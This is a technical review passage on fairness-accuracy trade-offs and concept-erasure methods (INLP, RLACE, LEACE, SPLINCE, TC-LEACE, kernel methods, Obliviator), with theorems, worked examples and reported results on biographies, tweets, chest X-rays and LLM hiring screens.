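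Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli prove that if α and β are both small, the groups' true positive rates, false positive rates and three measures of calibration (whether a score means the same thing in both groups) must also be close. The limits on these gaps shrink in proportion to the larger of α and β, and a linear program calculates them from α, β, the group sizes and the base rates. The producer does not need to know the task in advance, but someone has to measure β once the task is chosen.

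There is no useful guarantee for tasks that Z predicts badly. The researchers consider this a minor gap because people are unlikely to deploy inaccurate predictions. That seems optimistic, given that the field's standard examples include credit scoring on German Credit.

Different base rates also prevent α and β from both being zero. With r for one group's share of the population and s for the overall share of positive outcomes, their trade-off simplifies to

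β ≥ |b₁ − b₀| × (|b₁ − b₀| − α) × r(1 − r) / (s(1 − s))

On Adult, perfect hiding therefore forces a balanced error of at least about 2 percent in predicting income. This is again a bound on total error, and it is far below the error seen in practice. The researchers trained an encoder to reconstruct the records, without income labels, and added an MMD penalty to hide sex. A seven-layer network's balanced accuracy in guessing sex fell from 84.6 to 57.3 percent. Balanced accuracy for income fell from 81.1 to 68.1 percent, a loss of about two fifths of the advantage over guessing.

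The parity gap for income predictions fell from 0.177 to 0.029, within the calculated limit of 0.146. For true positive rates, the measured difference was 0.038, but the calculated limit was 1, which no difference in rates can exceed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the limits are not very useful. They also estimated α from the network they trained, so a stronger adversary could raise the limit of 0.146.

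Hiding the attribute reduced accuracy much less when it was unrelated to the target. In images of objects on a robot arm, the researchers hid whether an object was red or white, with shape, size and background independent of colour. The adversary's accuracy at predicting colour fell from 93.5 to 50.7 percent, about chance. Accuracy on the targets rose from 80.4 to 84.6 percent for shape and from 80.5 to 86.8 percent for size, but fell from 98.6 to 96.1 percent for background. When the researchers made shape depend on colour, accuracy on shape fell as the dependence grew, while accuracy on the other two targets barely fell.

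Face recognition comes close to predicting the sensitive attribute A itself, because a person's identity determines their sex. Hiding sex lowered the share of correct matches accepted from 94.4 to 86.8 percent, at a setting that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand. The system's first choice in a search for a person was right 34.3 percent of the time, down from 49.9 percent. Neural networks could still guess sex with about 75 percent balanced accuracy, though logistic regression reached only 52.6 percent.

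### When the population changes

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli assume that the people in the producer's data resemble those the user will judge. Lechner and colleagues show that without this assumption a guarantee can fail completely, even for demographic parity. If a decision rule does not give everyone the same decision, someone in one group gets a yes and someone in the other gets a no. In a population made up only of people like these two, the parity gap is 1, its maximum. An encoding that allows any such rule therefore cannot guarantee parity for every population.

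Such a population is extreme, and smaller changes increase the parity gap less. If the mix of people within each group changes by at most t₀ and t₁, measured by total variation distance, the largest possible gap grows by at most t₀ + t₁. A producer who has proved a limit of 0.05 can still guarantee a limit of 0.15 if each group's mix changes by at most 0.05.

A guarantee fails when a bank branch attracts different kinds of men or women from those in the training set. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a change in the groups' relative sizes, from 10,000 and 20,000 people in the training set to 80 and 37 applicants at the branch. That change alone does not affect the parity gap, which compares rates within groups.

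### If the labels are biased

All these losses count a decision as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded Y. Some researchers object that past discrimination can distort the record itself. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs and half of each group is qualified, but a prejudiced assessor records ten of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. A rule that approves exactly the qualified people satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes, but its measured error is 5 percent because it disagrees with ten of the 200 labels. A rule that copies the assessor has a measured error of zero, even though it wrongly rejects ten qualified women, 5 percent of all applicants.

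Zhao and Gordon's theorem still holds despite this objection, because it applies to the true labels as well as the recorded ones. The groups' errors must sum to at least 0.1 when measured against the recorded labels. Real loss is measured against the true labels, and for those the lower bound is zero.

Wick and others argued in 2019 that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false. They added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and compared models on the biased and unbiased versions. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits their results and distinguishes biased labels from bias in selecting who enters the data. Reweighing corrected the selection bias but not the label bias, so a method meant to undo discrimination may not correct the kind present in a given dataset.

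Dutta, Varshney and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there always exist ideal distributions on which a classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible, even though that classifier loses accuracy on the given dataset. The theorem does not show that the true population follows such a distribution.

Tests need a second, more trustworthy set of labels. *ABCFair* (2024) compares methods on a dataset about school performance that has both biased and less biased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, they lost accuracy on those labels but gained accuracy on the less biased ones. Methods with the best conventional trade-offs between fairness and accuracy did worse on the less biased labels. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a milder effect in synthetic data, where a fair method appeared less useful than an unfair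 one on proxy labels but was about as useful on the true outcome. Neither was as useful as the best fair policy.

The objection depends on assumptions about how the records went wrong. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unbiased true label exists and that a possibly biased person, who otherwise tried to be accurate, assigned the recorded one. It reweights the records so that training on them corresponds to training on the true labels. The recorded labels alone cannot confirm these assumptions. Recorded base rates of 50 and 40 percent could come from ten misjudged women or from a real difference in qualifications, and in the second case parity causes real mistakes. On Adult the label is income itself, so a user who wants to predict income loses accuracy, whatever caused the pay gap between men and women.

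Even if the labels are biased, hiding A may be the wrong correction. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses assessors who mark some qualified members of one group as unqualified. Under certain conditions, requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier, but requiring demographic parity or equalized odds does not. The job applicant example shows why equalized odds fails. The correct rule approves everyone the assessor marked as qualified, so the recorded true positive rate is 100 percent for both sexes. But it also approves ten of the 60 women marked as unqualified and none of the men marked as unqualified, so the recorded false positive rates differ. The correct rule satisfies demographic parity only because both groups in the example have the same true base rate.

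## Removing the attribute by linear projection, from 2020

A word embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and others tried to remove gender from word embeddings by deleting a single direction. According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), their method took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main direction those differences share, and set every gender-neutral word's component along it to zero. A data producer can edit finished embeddings this way without retraining the network that made them.

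In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods for word embeddings and concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias. One could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "chemist" may have no component along the he–she direction and still be close to other science words that leaned male before debiasing.

One difficulty is that people don't know which directions to delete. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten directions that came from hand-picked word pairs, such as "mother" and "father", but a linear classifier could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7 percent accuracy.

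### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues let classifiers find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess A from the embeddings. Call its weights w, scaled to length one.
2. Replace each embedding x with x − (wᵀx)w. The classifier now gives everybody the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and delete its direction too. Stop when no linear classifier beats always guessing the more common group.

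Removing ten directions found this way cut the classifier's accuracy on the word embeddings from 100 percent to 54.4 percent, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3 percent. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent, as expected, because the method is designed only for linear erasure. Much of the pattern that Gonen and Goldberg had found also remained. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and the share of its neighbours that had leaned male or female fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

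Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each round changes the distance between two embeddings by at most the difference between their positions along the deleted direction. This limit on distortion does not bound the lost accuracy.

They measured that loss on 393,423 short biographies from the web, where the task was to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over the professions, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

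| Embedding | Accuracy before / after | Gap before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2 / 80.1 | 0.203 / 0.124 |
| FastText word embeddings | 78.1 / 73.0 | 0.184 / 0.089 |
| BERT, a neural language model | 80.9 / 75.2 | 0.184 / 0.095 |

For BERT the method used 300 classifiers, so it deleted up to 300 directions to hide one yes-or-no attribute.

Another experiment varied how strongly the attribute and the target were related. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the attribute was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When the attribute was unrelated to the target, removing it lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English, removing it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 percent and the gap in true positive rates between the two dialects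 from 0.45 to 0.15.

Zhao and Gordon's theorem would cap accuracy at 70 percent in the second case if the classifier had to satisfy demographic parity. Ravfogel and colleagues instead pushed towards equal true positive rates, by training the classifier in each round on tweets from one randomly chosen class, happy or sad. No comparable lower bound applies to that goal, so some of the 17-point loss may have been avoidable.

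*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found that far fewer directions could be enough. Its method, RLACE, plays a game between a linear adversary with weights θ and a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(A, θᵀPx)

RLACE trains the adversary to minimize its loss and the projection to maximize that same loss. The set of projections makes the problem non-convex, so RLACE solves a convex relaxation, as Olfat and Aswani did for fair PCA. In the experiments, deleting one direction was enough to remove the linear traces of gender.

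### The condition for linear erasure

Nora Belrose and colleagues explained why one direction is enough in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. They prove that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear model predicts A from Z better than a constant, under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.
- Both groups have the same average Z.
- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with A.

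Equal averages are enough because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each person's Z with their group's average can't raise a linear model's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the replacement gives everyone the same Z, so the model outputs a constant. This constant does at least as well as the model did on the real data.

Closed-form fair PCA already meets this condition, and it has the same limitation: decisions that use a cutoff can still differ between groups whose averages match. What LEACE adds is the smallest edit that meets it. Write f for the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix. For a yes-or-no attribute, the general formula in the paper simplifies to

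r(x) = x − [ s(x) / (fᵀΣ⁻¹f) ] f, where s(x) = fᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

The score s(x) is, up to scale, the best linear guess at A. LEACE therefore subtracts from each coordinate the amount by which it tends to rise with that guess. Fair PCA's first step also moves each record along f, but by an amount that ignores the correlations between features.

### Why no linear edit is smaller

Belrose and colleagues give two proofs that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear edit that erases A. The second proof is short if A has two values.

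Each coordinate of the edited embedding is a linear function t of the original features, plus a constant. Multiplying out the covariances shows that t has zero covariance with A exactly when it has zero covariance with s. So the task for each coordinate xᵢ is to find the closest t uncorrelated with s.

We can treat linear functions of the features as vectors, with covariance as the inner product. "Uncorrelated" then means "perpendicular", and the closest vector to xᵢ that is perpendicular to s is xᵢ minus its projection onto s, which is the LEACE formula. By Pythagoras' theorem, any other permitted choice is further from xᵢ. Because LEACE is best for each coordinate separately, it is also best under any weighting of the coordinates.

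The paper shows the difference this makes in an example with two features. The first is 1 or −1 at random and unrelated to A. The second equals the first plus 1 in one group and the first minus 1 in the other.

| Edit | What is left | Mean squared change | Linear traces of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, one round | first feature ± ½, twice | 0.5 | yes |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | nothing | 3 | none |
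| Delete the component along f | first feature, and a zero | 2 | none |
| LEACE | first feature, twice | 1 | none |

I worked out the two rows on nullspace projection myself; they are not in the paper. The first classifier learns to subtract one feature from the other, which separates the groups perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves a single number, and applying a cutoff to it still identifies the group correctly three times in four. The second round deletes the only remaining direction, which also removes a feature that never contained any information about A.

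In tests on BERT embeddings of the biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance after LEACE, which ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy was 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158, leaving only about a third of the improvement in fairness. The gap after refitting is the relevant one for a data producer, because a user who buys erased data would normally fit a new model.

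If nobody retrains the model after the edit, a smaller edit can do much less damage. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, the smaller edit, and to 3.24 with a perpendicular projection that deletes the same linear information. A model that predicts each word only from how common it is would score 2.90. Deleting random directions had almost no effect.

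If the producer knows everyone's group at the time of release, shifting each group's records so that the group's average equals the overall average also works and changes the data even less. Correlation Remover makes the same shift, and as described earlier, the shifted decimals can reveal who is in which group.

### Least distortion is not least loss

LEACE minimises how far the data move, and its formula doesn't contain Y, but the accuracy a user loses depends on Y. A short calculation, which is not in the LEACE paper, shows this.

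Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that LEACE then simply deletes the component along the difference in group averages. Let u be the unit vector in that direction. Let Y also have mean 0 and variance 1, and let c be the vector of each feature's correlation with Y.

A linear prediction v·x has the mean squared error

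1 − 2 v·c + ‖v‖²

which is smallest at v = c. The share of Y's variance that the best linear model explains, R², is therefore ‖c‖². After the erasure, a user can only use weights perpendicular to u. The best such weights are c minus its component along u, which gives

R² after erasure = ‖c‖² − (u·c)²

Take two features with correlations c = (0.6, 0.3), so that R² starts at 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

| Direction erased | Mean squared change | (u·c)² | R² left |
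|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.4356 | 0.0144 |

Both edits move the data equally far, and each is the smallest that erases its attribute, but one user loses a fifth of the explained variance and the other loses 97 percent.

The result extends to correlated features, because one can first transform them into uncorrelated ones without changing what a linear model can do. The fall in R² is then the squared correlation between Y and s(X), the best linear guess at A. This formula for degradation is exact when the loss is squared error and users fit linear models. Only a producer who has Y can compute it before releasing anything.

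Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the same kind of damage in real networks. They erase one concept with LEACE and record the proportional drop in another concept's predictability. In the example above, those drops would be 0.20 and 0.97. They also tried transforming embeddings to separate the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and attribute, rose by about 22 points on average, while leakage stayed similar.

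### Keeping the covariance with the label

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the producer a way to use Y. Their method, SPLINCE, adds a second requirement to LEACE's:

Cov(r(X), A) = 0 and Cov(r(X), Y) = Cov(X, Y)

Among the linear edits that satisfy both, it picks the one with the least mean squared change. A solution exists unless the features' covariances with Y point in the same direction as their covariances with A.

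For many users, this makes no difference to accuracy. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if a user refits a linear model without regularisation, every projection that deletes the same direction leads to the same predictions, because the refitted weights compensate for any difference between the projections. In the example with u = (0.8, 0.6), R² is 0.0144 after SPLINCE too. So LEACE's minimal distortion doesn't help this user either, and fair PCA's first step would work equally well.

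The choice of projection can change predictions in two cases. The first is when the model is trained with regularisation, which penalises large weights. SPLINCE enlarges the remaining signal about Y, so the model can use it with smaller weights and a smaller penalty. The second is when a user feeds the erased data to an old model without refitting it, which is usual with large language models because refitting them is expensive.

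Even then, SPLINCE isn't always better. If the old model used the least-squares weights c, those weights already give the best linear predictions from data erased with LEACE. After SPLINCE, the same weights give a mean squared error of about 14 in the example, compared with 1 for always predicting the average. To keep the covariance with Y, SPLINCE has to stretch the data so much that the mean squared change is 31.25, not 1. I calculated these figures myself, but Holsteg and colleagues warn that SPLINCE can distort embeddings heavily. They say they lack a theory of when it should beat LEACE, and they leave guarantees about the task loss to future work.

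Their experiments were more encouraging. They classified biographies and toxic comments with regularised logistic regression, and gradually strengthened the correlation between the attribute and the label in the training data. When that correlation was strong, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE on test data without it.

They also edited the last layer of three Llama language models to stop them relying on stereotypes when choosing between "he" and "she", while keeping factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before editing, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods removed the stereotype's effect. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE strengthened the factual cue rather than just preserving it, for example raising the figure from 15.7 to 24.3.

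### Leakage among people with the same label

He, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing A across the whole population can leave it exposed among people with the same Y, a problem they call conditional leakage. This leakage probably helps explain why the gap in the biographies came back after refitting, since that gap compares men and women within each profession.

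The proof starts from the law of total covariance. Let q be the share of people with Y = 1, let C₁ and C₀ be the covariances of Z with A among people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, let m₁ and m₀ be the average Z in those two classes, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of each class with A = 1. Then

Cov(Z, A) = q C₁ + (1 − q) C₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If A and Y are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. If Z is still useful to a linear model that predicts Y, m₁ and m₀ also differ. The last term is then nonzero, so C₁ and C₀ can't both be zero, and a linear model can detect A within at least one class of Y. This is the linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. It applies to both LEACE and SPLINCE.

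He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Y was whether the patient had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and A was whether a chest tube was visible, which reveals past treatment. Of the patients with a tube, 88 percent had a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of the others.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. It averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without, and erasure has to remove this difference of 0.77. If it does so by lowering the score of everyone with a tube, patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube drop to an average of 0.23, not far above healthy patients without a tube, who average 0. Patients with a pneumothorax but no tube still average 1, so the score can now be used to tell which pneumothorax patients had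 a tube.

Each figure below is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes only the covariance with A within each diagnosis.

| | Unaltered | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
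| Guessing the tube, whole population | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Guessing the tube within a diagnosis, linear adversary | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Guessing the tube within a diagnosis, better of two adversaries | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

An ordinary audit would have passed the LEACE version, because the adversary scored only 0.804 across the whole population, below the 0.886 achieved by predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still contained a good deal of information about past treatment.

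Some of the linear leakage comes from fitting the erasure on one set of patients and applying it to another. To separate out this effect, He and colleagues refitted both methods on the released records. The linear adversary then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

TC-LEACE cut the linear model's loss by about three quarters and leaked about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did. However, it needs labels for Y and leaves the overall association between Z and A in place. It suits a producer who wants to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, but not one who wants demographic parity, because a user can still give the groups very different rates of positive decisions.

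The worst result came from a published method for medical embeddings that subtracts each group's average, which requires knowing everyone's group at release. A neural network was *better* at guessing the tube within a diagnosis after this edit than with the unaltered embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142.

### Forecasting the loss

He and colleagues also estimate the cost of global erasure before anyone erases anything. The estimate concerns how well a linear score ranks patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube above patients with neither. Assume that the score follows bell curves with the same spread in all four combinations of Y and A, and that the average scores of the two diagnoses are Δ standard deviations apart in both groups. Let β be the difference in base rates, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Erasure then changes the chance of ranking such a pair correctly from Φ(Δ/√2) to

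Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

Among the patients without a tube, the unaltered data gave 0.886, which corresponds to Δ = 1.7. With β = 0.77, the formula predicts 0.61, and the measured figure after LEACE was 0.614. The researchers forecast a total loss of 0.146 from comparing patients across the two groups, and the measured loss was 0.128.

They repeated the exercise with 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, and four image networks. The forecasts were off by about 0.003 on average, which is small even relative to the average loss of 0.011 to 0.014, and they explained at least 92 percent of the variation between pairs. A producer who has labels for both Y and A can therefore get a usable estimate of the lost accuracy in advance, which most of the literature doesn't provide. The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold, because it depends on the bell curves and on the assumption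 that rankings within each group stay the same. It also greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, which can use traces of Y that a linear model can't.

TC-LEACE helped little on most of the CelebA pairs, which were only weakly associated. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although it removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss in the most strongly associated third. After LEACE, neural networks could still recover between 91.5 and 97.3 percent of the conditional leakage.

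### Race and gender directions in hiring models

A company that uses a language model to screen job applicants can apply a similar edit inside the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés that differed only in names suggesting the candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the groups' interview rates were nearly equal. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

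To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of synthetic prompts and computed the difference between the groups' average activations (the numbers inside the network) at each layer. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction u. While the model reads a résumé, they change every activation v to

v − (u·v − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Everyone ends up at the midpoint. Setting the position to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials, presumably because zero was far from any value they normally produce.

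The formula resembles LEACE but lacks its guarantee. Gaintseva and colleagues' proof requires uncorrelated features, and dividing by standard deviations doesn't remove correlations. The averages also come from synthetic prompts, not from the résumés.

In four open models, the edit still cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also helped when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from prompts about other things, so they seem to capture race more generally than a list of names would.

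Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much the edit degraded the models. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. An employer would care whether the edited model still picks the better candidates, but Karvonen and Marks couldn't measure that because they had no record of who was good at the job.

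## Removing nonlinear traces of the attribute, from 2022

LEACE and SPLINCE remove only what a linear model can use, so a nonlinear model may still recover the attribute. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, z, which is −1 or 1 for people in group 0 and −3 or 3 for people in group 1, with both values equally common within each group. Both groups average zero, so z has no covariance with A and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But z² is 1 for everybody in group 0 and 9 for everybody in group 1. A bank that approves people when z² is above 4 therefore approves everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which is a parity gap of 1, the maximum.

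A producer could hide the group perfectly here by releasing only the sign of z, since positive and negative values are equally common in both groups. The only linear edit that hides the group perfectly is one that gives everyone the same value.

### Kernels

A linear method can handle squares if the data includes a column for z². Kernel methods extend this idea by turning each record x into a long list φ(x) of nonlinear features and running a linear algorithm on the lists. Many linear algorithms need only the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′), which a kernel function k(x, x′) computes without writing out the lists. For example, k(z, z′) = zz′ + (zz′)² corresponds to the list (z, z²). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2γ²), corresponds to an infinite list.

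In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel and others applied RLACE's minimax game to φ(x), the list of features that a kernel defines for an input x. The adversary is linear in φ(x), so it can be very nonlinear in x, and the projection removes directions from φ(x). This hid the attribute from adversaries that used the chosen kernel, but not from other nonlinear adversaries.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that an adversary can apply another nonlinear function to the remaining features. With the list (z, z²), the groups' averages are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so the projection deletes z² and keeps z. A linear adversary can no longer find A in the list, but anyone can recover z² by squaring z. Tests on tweets in *KINDER* fit this explanation. Kernelized erasure cut the differences between two dialect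 groups' averages, covariances and third moments by about 70 percent overall, but a general measure of dependence on dialect did not fall.

### How much information has to go

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much Z can still reveal about X if it reveals nothing about A. They assumed that X has finitely many values, that no value occurs in more than one group, and that the erasure function sees only X.

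A constant Z always hides A, so the question is whether Z can hide A and still contain some information. The paper shows that it can whenever X has more possible values than A. A counting argument gives the same result. Let Z be a yes-or-no answer, and choose a probability of "yes" for each value of X. Z hides A if the average probability is one half in every group, which gives one equation per group. If X has more values than there are groups, the equations have a solution in which the probabilities are not all the same.

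The most that such a Z can keep is

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

This is the earlier ceiling on I(Z; Y), with the whole record X in place of Y and no leakage about A.

So erasure must remove at least H(X) − H(X | A), the information X contains about A. If X fully determines which of two equally large groups a record belongs to, this is one bit, however long the record is. In the example, z has four equally likely values, or two bits, and keeping only its sign preserves one of them.

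Some erasure functions reach this ceiling. If the groups' distributions are the same apart from the labels, Balunović and colleagues' pairing does so, by giving equally common values in the two groups the same code. When several values are equally common, any matching among them reaches the ceiling. In the example there are two:

| Group | z | Sign code | Crossed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | a | a |
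| 0 | 1 | b | b |
| 1 | −3 | a | b |
| 1 | 3 | b | a |

Both codes hide the group perfectly and keep one bit about z. Suppose a user wants to predict whether z is positive. The sign code allows perfect predictions, but the crossed code is no help, because half the people with each value of it have a positive z. A producer can therefore keep as much information as possible about X and still produce a code that is useless for a user's task. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure task loss but prove nothing about it.

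### When the groups' distributions differ

If the groups' distributions do not match, the erasure function has to use some randomness. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common distribution of codes, Q, and look for the least random way to turn each group's distribution into Q. Finding the best way is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. They choose Q by an automated search or use one of the groups' own distributions, and using a group's own distribution often worked better.

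The paper states that no erasure function can reach the ceiling in this case. That is true of functions without randomness, but a random code with more values can reach it, as shown by an example that isn't in the paper. Two equally large groups have the same two possible records. These records are equally common in group 0, but make up 75 and 25 percent of group 1.

| Record | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
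|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, first half | always | | |
| Group 0, second half | | half the time | half the time |
| Group 1, common record | two times in three | one time in three | |
| Group 1, rare record | | | always |

In both groups, the three codes have frequencies of 50, 25 and 25 percent, so the code gives no information about A. Anyone who knows a person's group can work out the record from the code. Z therefore keeps all of H(X | A), which is 0.91 bits. If Q were an even split between two codes, Z would keep only 0.66 bits.

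On synthetic data whose groups had matching distributions, the method reached the ceiling. When the researchers hid religion in OpenAI embeddings of online comments and then predicted how toxic each comment was, the squared error rose only slightly. But real embeddings are continuous and have thousands of coordinates, so the researchers had to estimate the groups' distributions from a sample. If those estimates are inaccurate, perfect erasure is not guaranteed.

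### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues address the harder problem of training an encoder whose output hides A even after an adversary maps it into a kernel's feature space. Their method, Obliviator, measures leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the sum of the squared covariances between the kernel features of Z and those of A. In the example with the list (z, z²), the covariances with A are 0 and ¼ × (9 − 1) = 2, so the HSIC is 4. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, the HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is a constant multiple of the maximum mean discrepancy that Louizos and colleagues used in 2015.

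Obliviator repeats two steps, starting from the original embeddings X:

1. Train a neural network that turns the current data Xᵢ into Z and minimises HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y). Without task labels, leave out the last term.
2. Among the nonlinear features of Z that have no covariance with A, keep those that vary most with X, Xᵢ and Y. They become the data for the next round.

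Akbari and colleagues expect a single long optimisation to end in a poor solution, because it can easily drop weak signals about the task. The second step makes those signals more prominent before the next round of erasure. After each round, they train several nonlinear adversaries and record the best one's accuracy and the task accuracy. These results give the usual trade-off curve, but the curve follows one erasure from start to finish.

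They tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two tasks with tweets, where the hidden attribute was the writer's dialect, a stand-in for race. With BERT models fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method still left the adversaries 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Obliviator brought their accuracy close to that baseline on all three tasks.

Task accuracy falls as more of A is erased, and how fast it falls depends mainly on whether the method can use the task labels, Y. Hiding dialect in the tweets reduced accuracy very little with the labels and more without them. The labels mattered most in the last rounds, when the remaining information about A is entangled with the task. Accuracy fell further on the biographies. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reran Obliviator on BERT's embeddings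 until adversaries guessed gender correctly only about 56 percent of the time (always guessing "male" gives 53.7). By then, accuracy in predicting professions had fallen from about 80 percent to 61 with labels and 56 without.

Akbari and colleagues do not bound this loss of accuracy. The weights τ, like γ in the adversarial methods, set the relative importance of keeping accuracy and removing the attribute. They don't limit the loss, so a producer learns its size only by running the method.

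Embeddings from newer language models lost less accuracy, and Akbari and colleagues call the loss mild for DeepSeek's 7B model. They infer that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". This can only be part of the explanation, because if men and women in the data have different mixes of professions, the base-rate lower bound applies to every encoder, however good.

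Using Ravfogel and colleagues' set-up with tweets, they also found that accuracy fell faster during erasure when dialect and sentiment were more strongly associated. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the HSIC, but the same bound may explain it, because the bound tightens as the association grows, even with a perfect estimate.

### An autoencoder that is given the attribute

The method that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 is simpler. They train an autoencoder whose decoder receives A separately, as in Louizos and colleagues' design, and minimise

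average of ‖x − d(e(x), A)‖² + λ × HSIC(Z, A)

where e is the encoder, d is the decoder and Z = e(x). Training uses no task labels.

The theory assumes that each embedding is made from A and U, where U is everything else about the text. It also assumes that U is independent of A and that different combinations of U and A give different embeddings. If the decoder rebuilds every embedding exactly and Z is independent of A, then Z keeps H(X | A) of information about X, the most any representation hiding A can keep.

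They also prove a version for imperfect reconstruction. Let ε be the mean squared reconstruction error, and suppose that, within a group, a small change in the embedding corresponds to a change in U at most L times as large. Someone who has both Z and A can then recover U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε.

This still doesn't bound task loss, because the user normally has Z but not A. The crossed code meets all the conditions with ε = 0. A decoder that knows the group can rebuild z exactly from the code, but a user who doesn't know the group can't tell whether z is positive.

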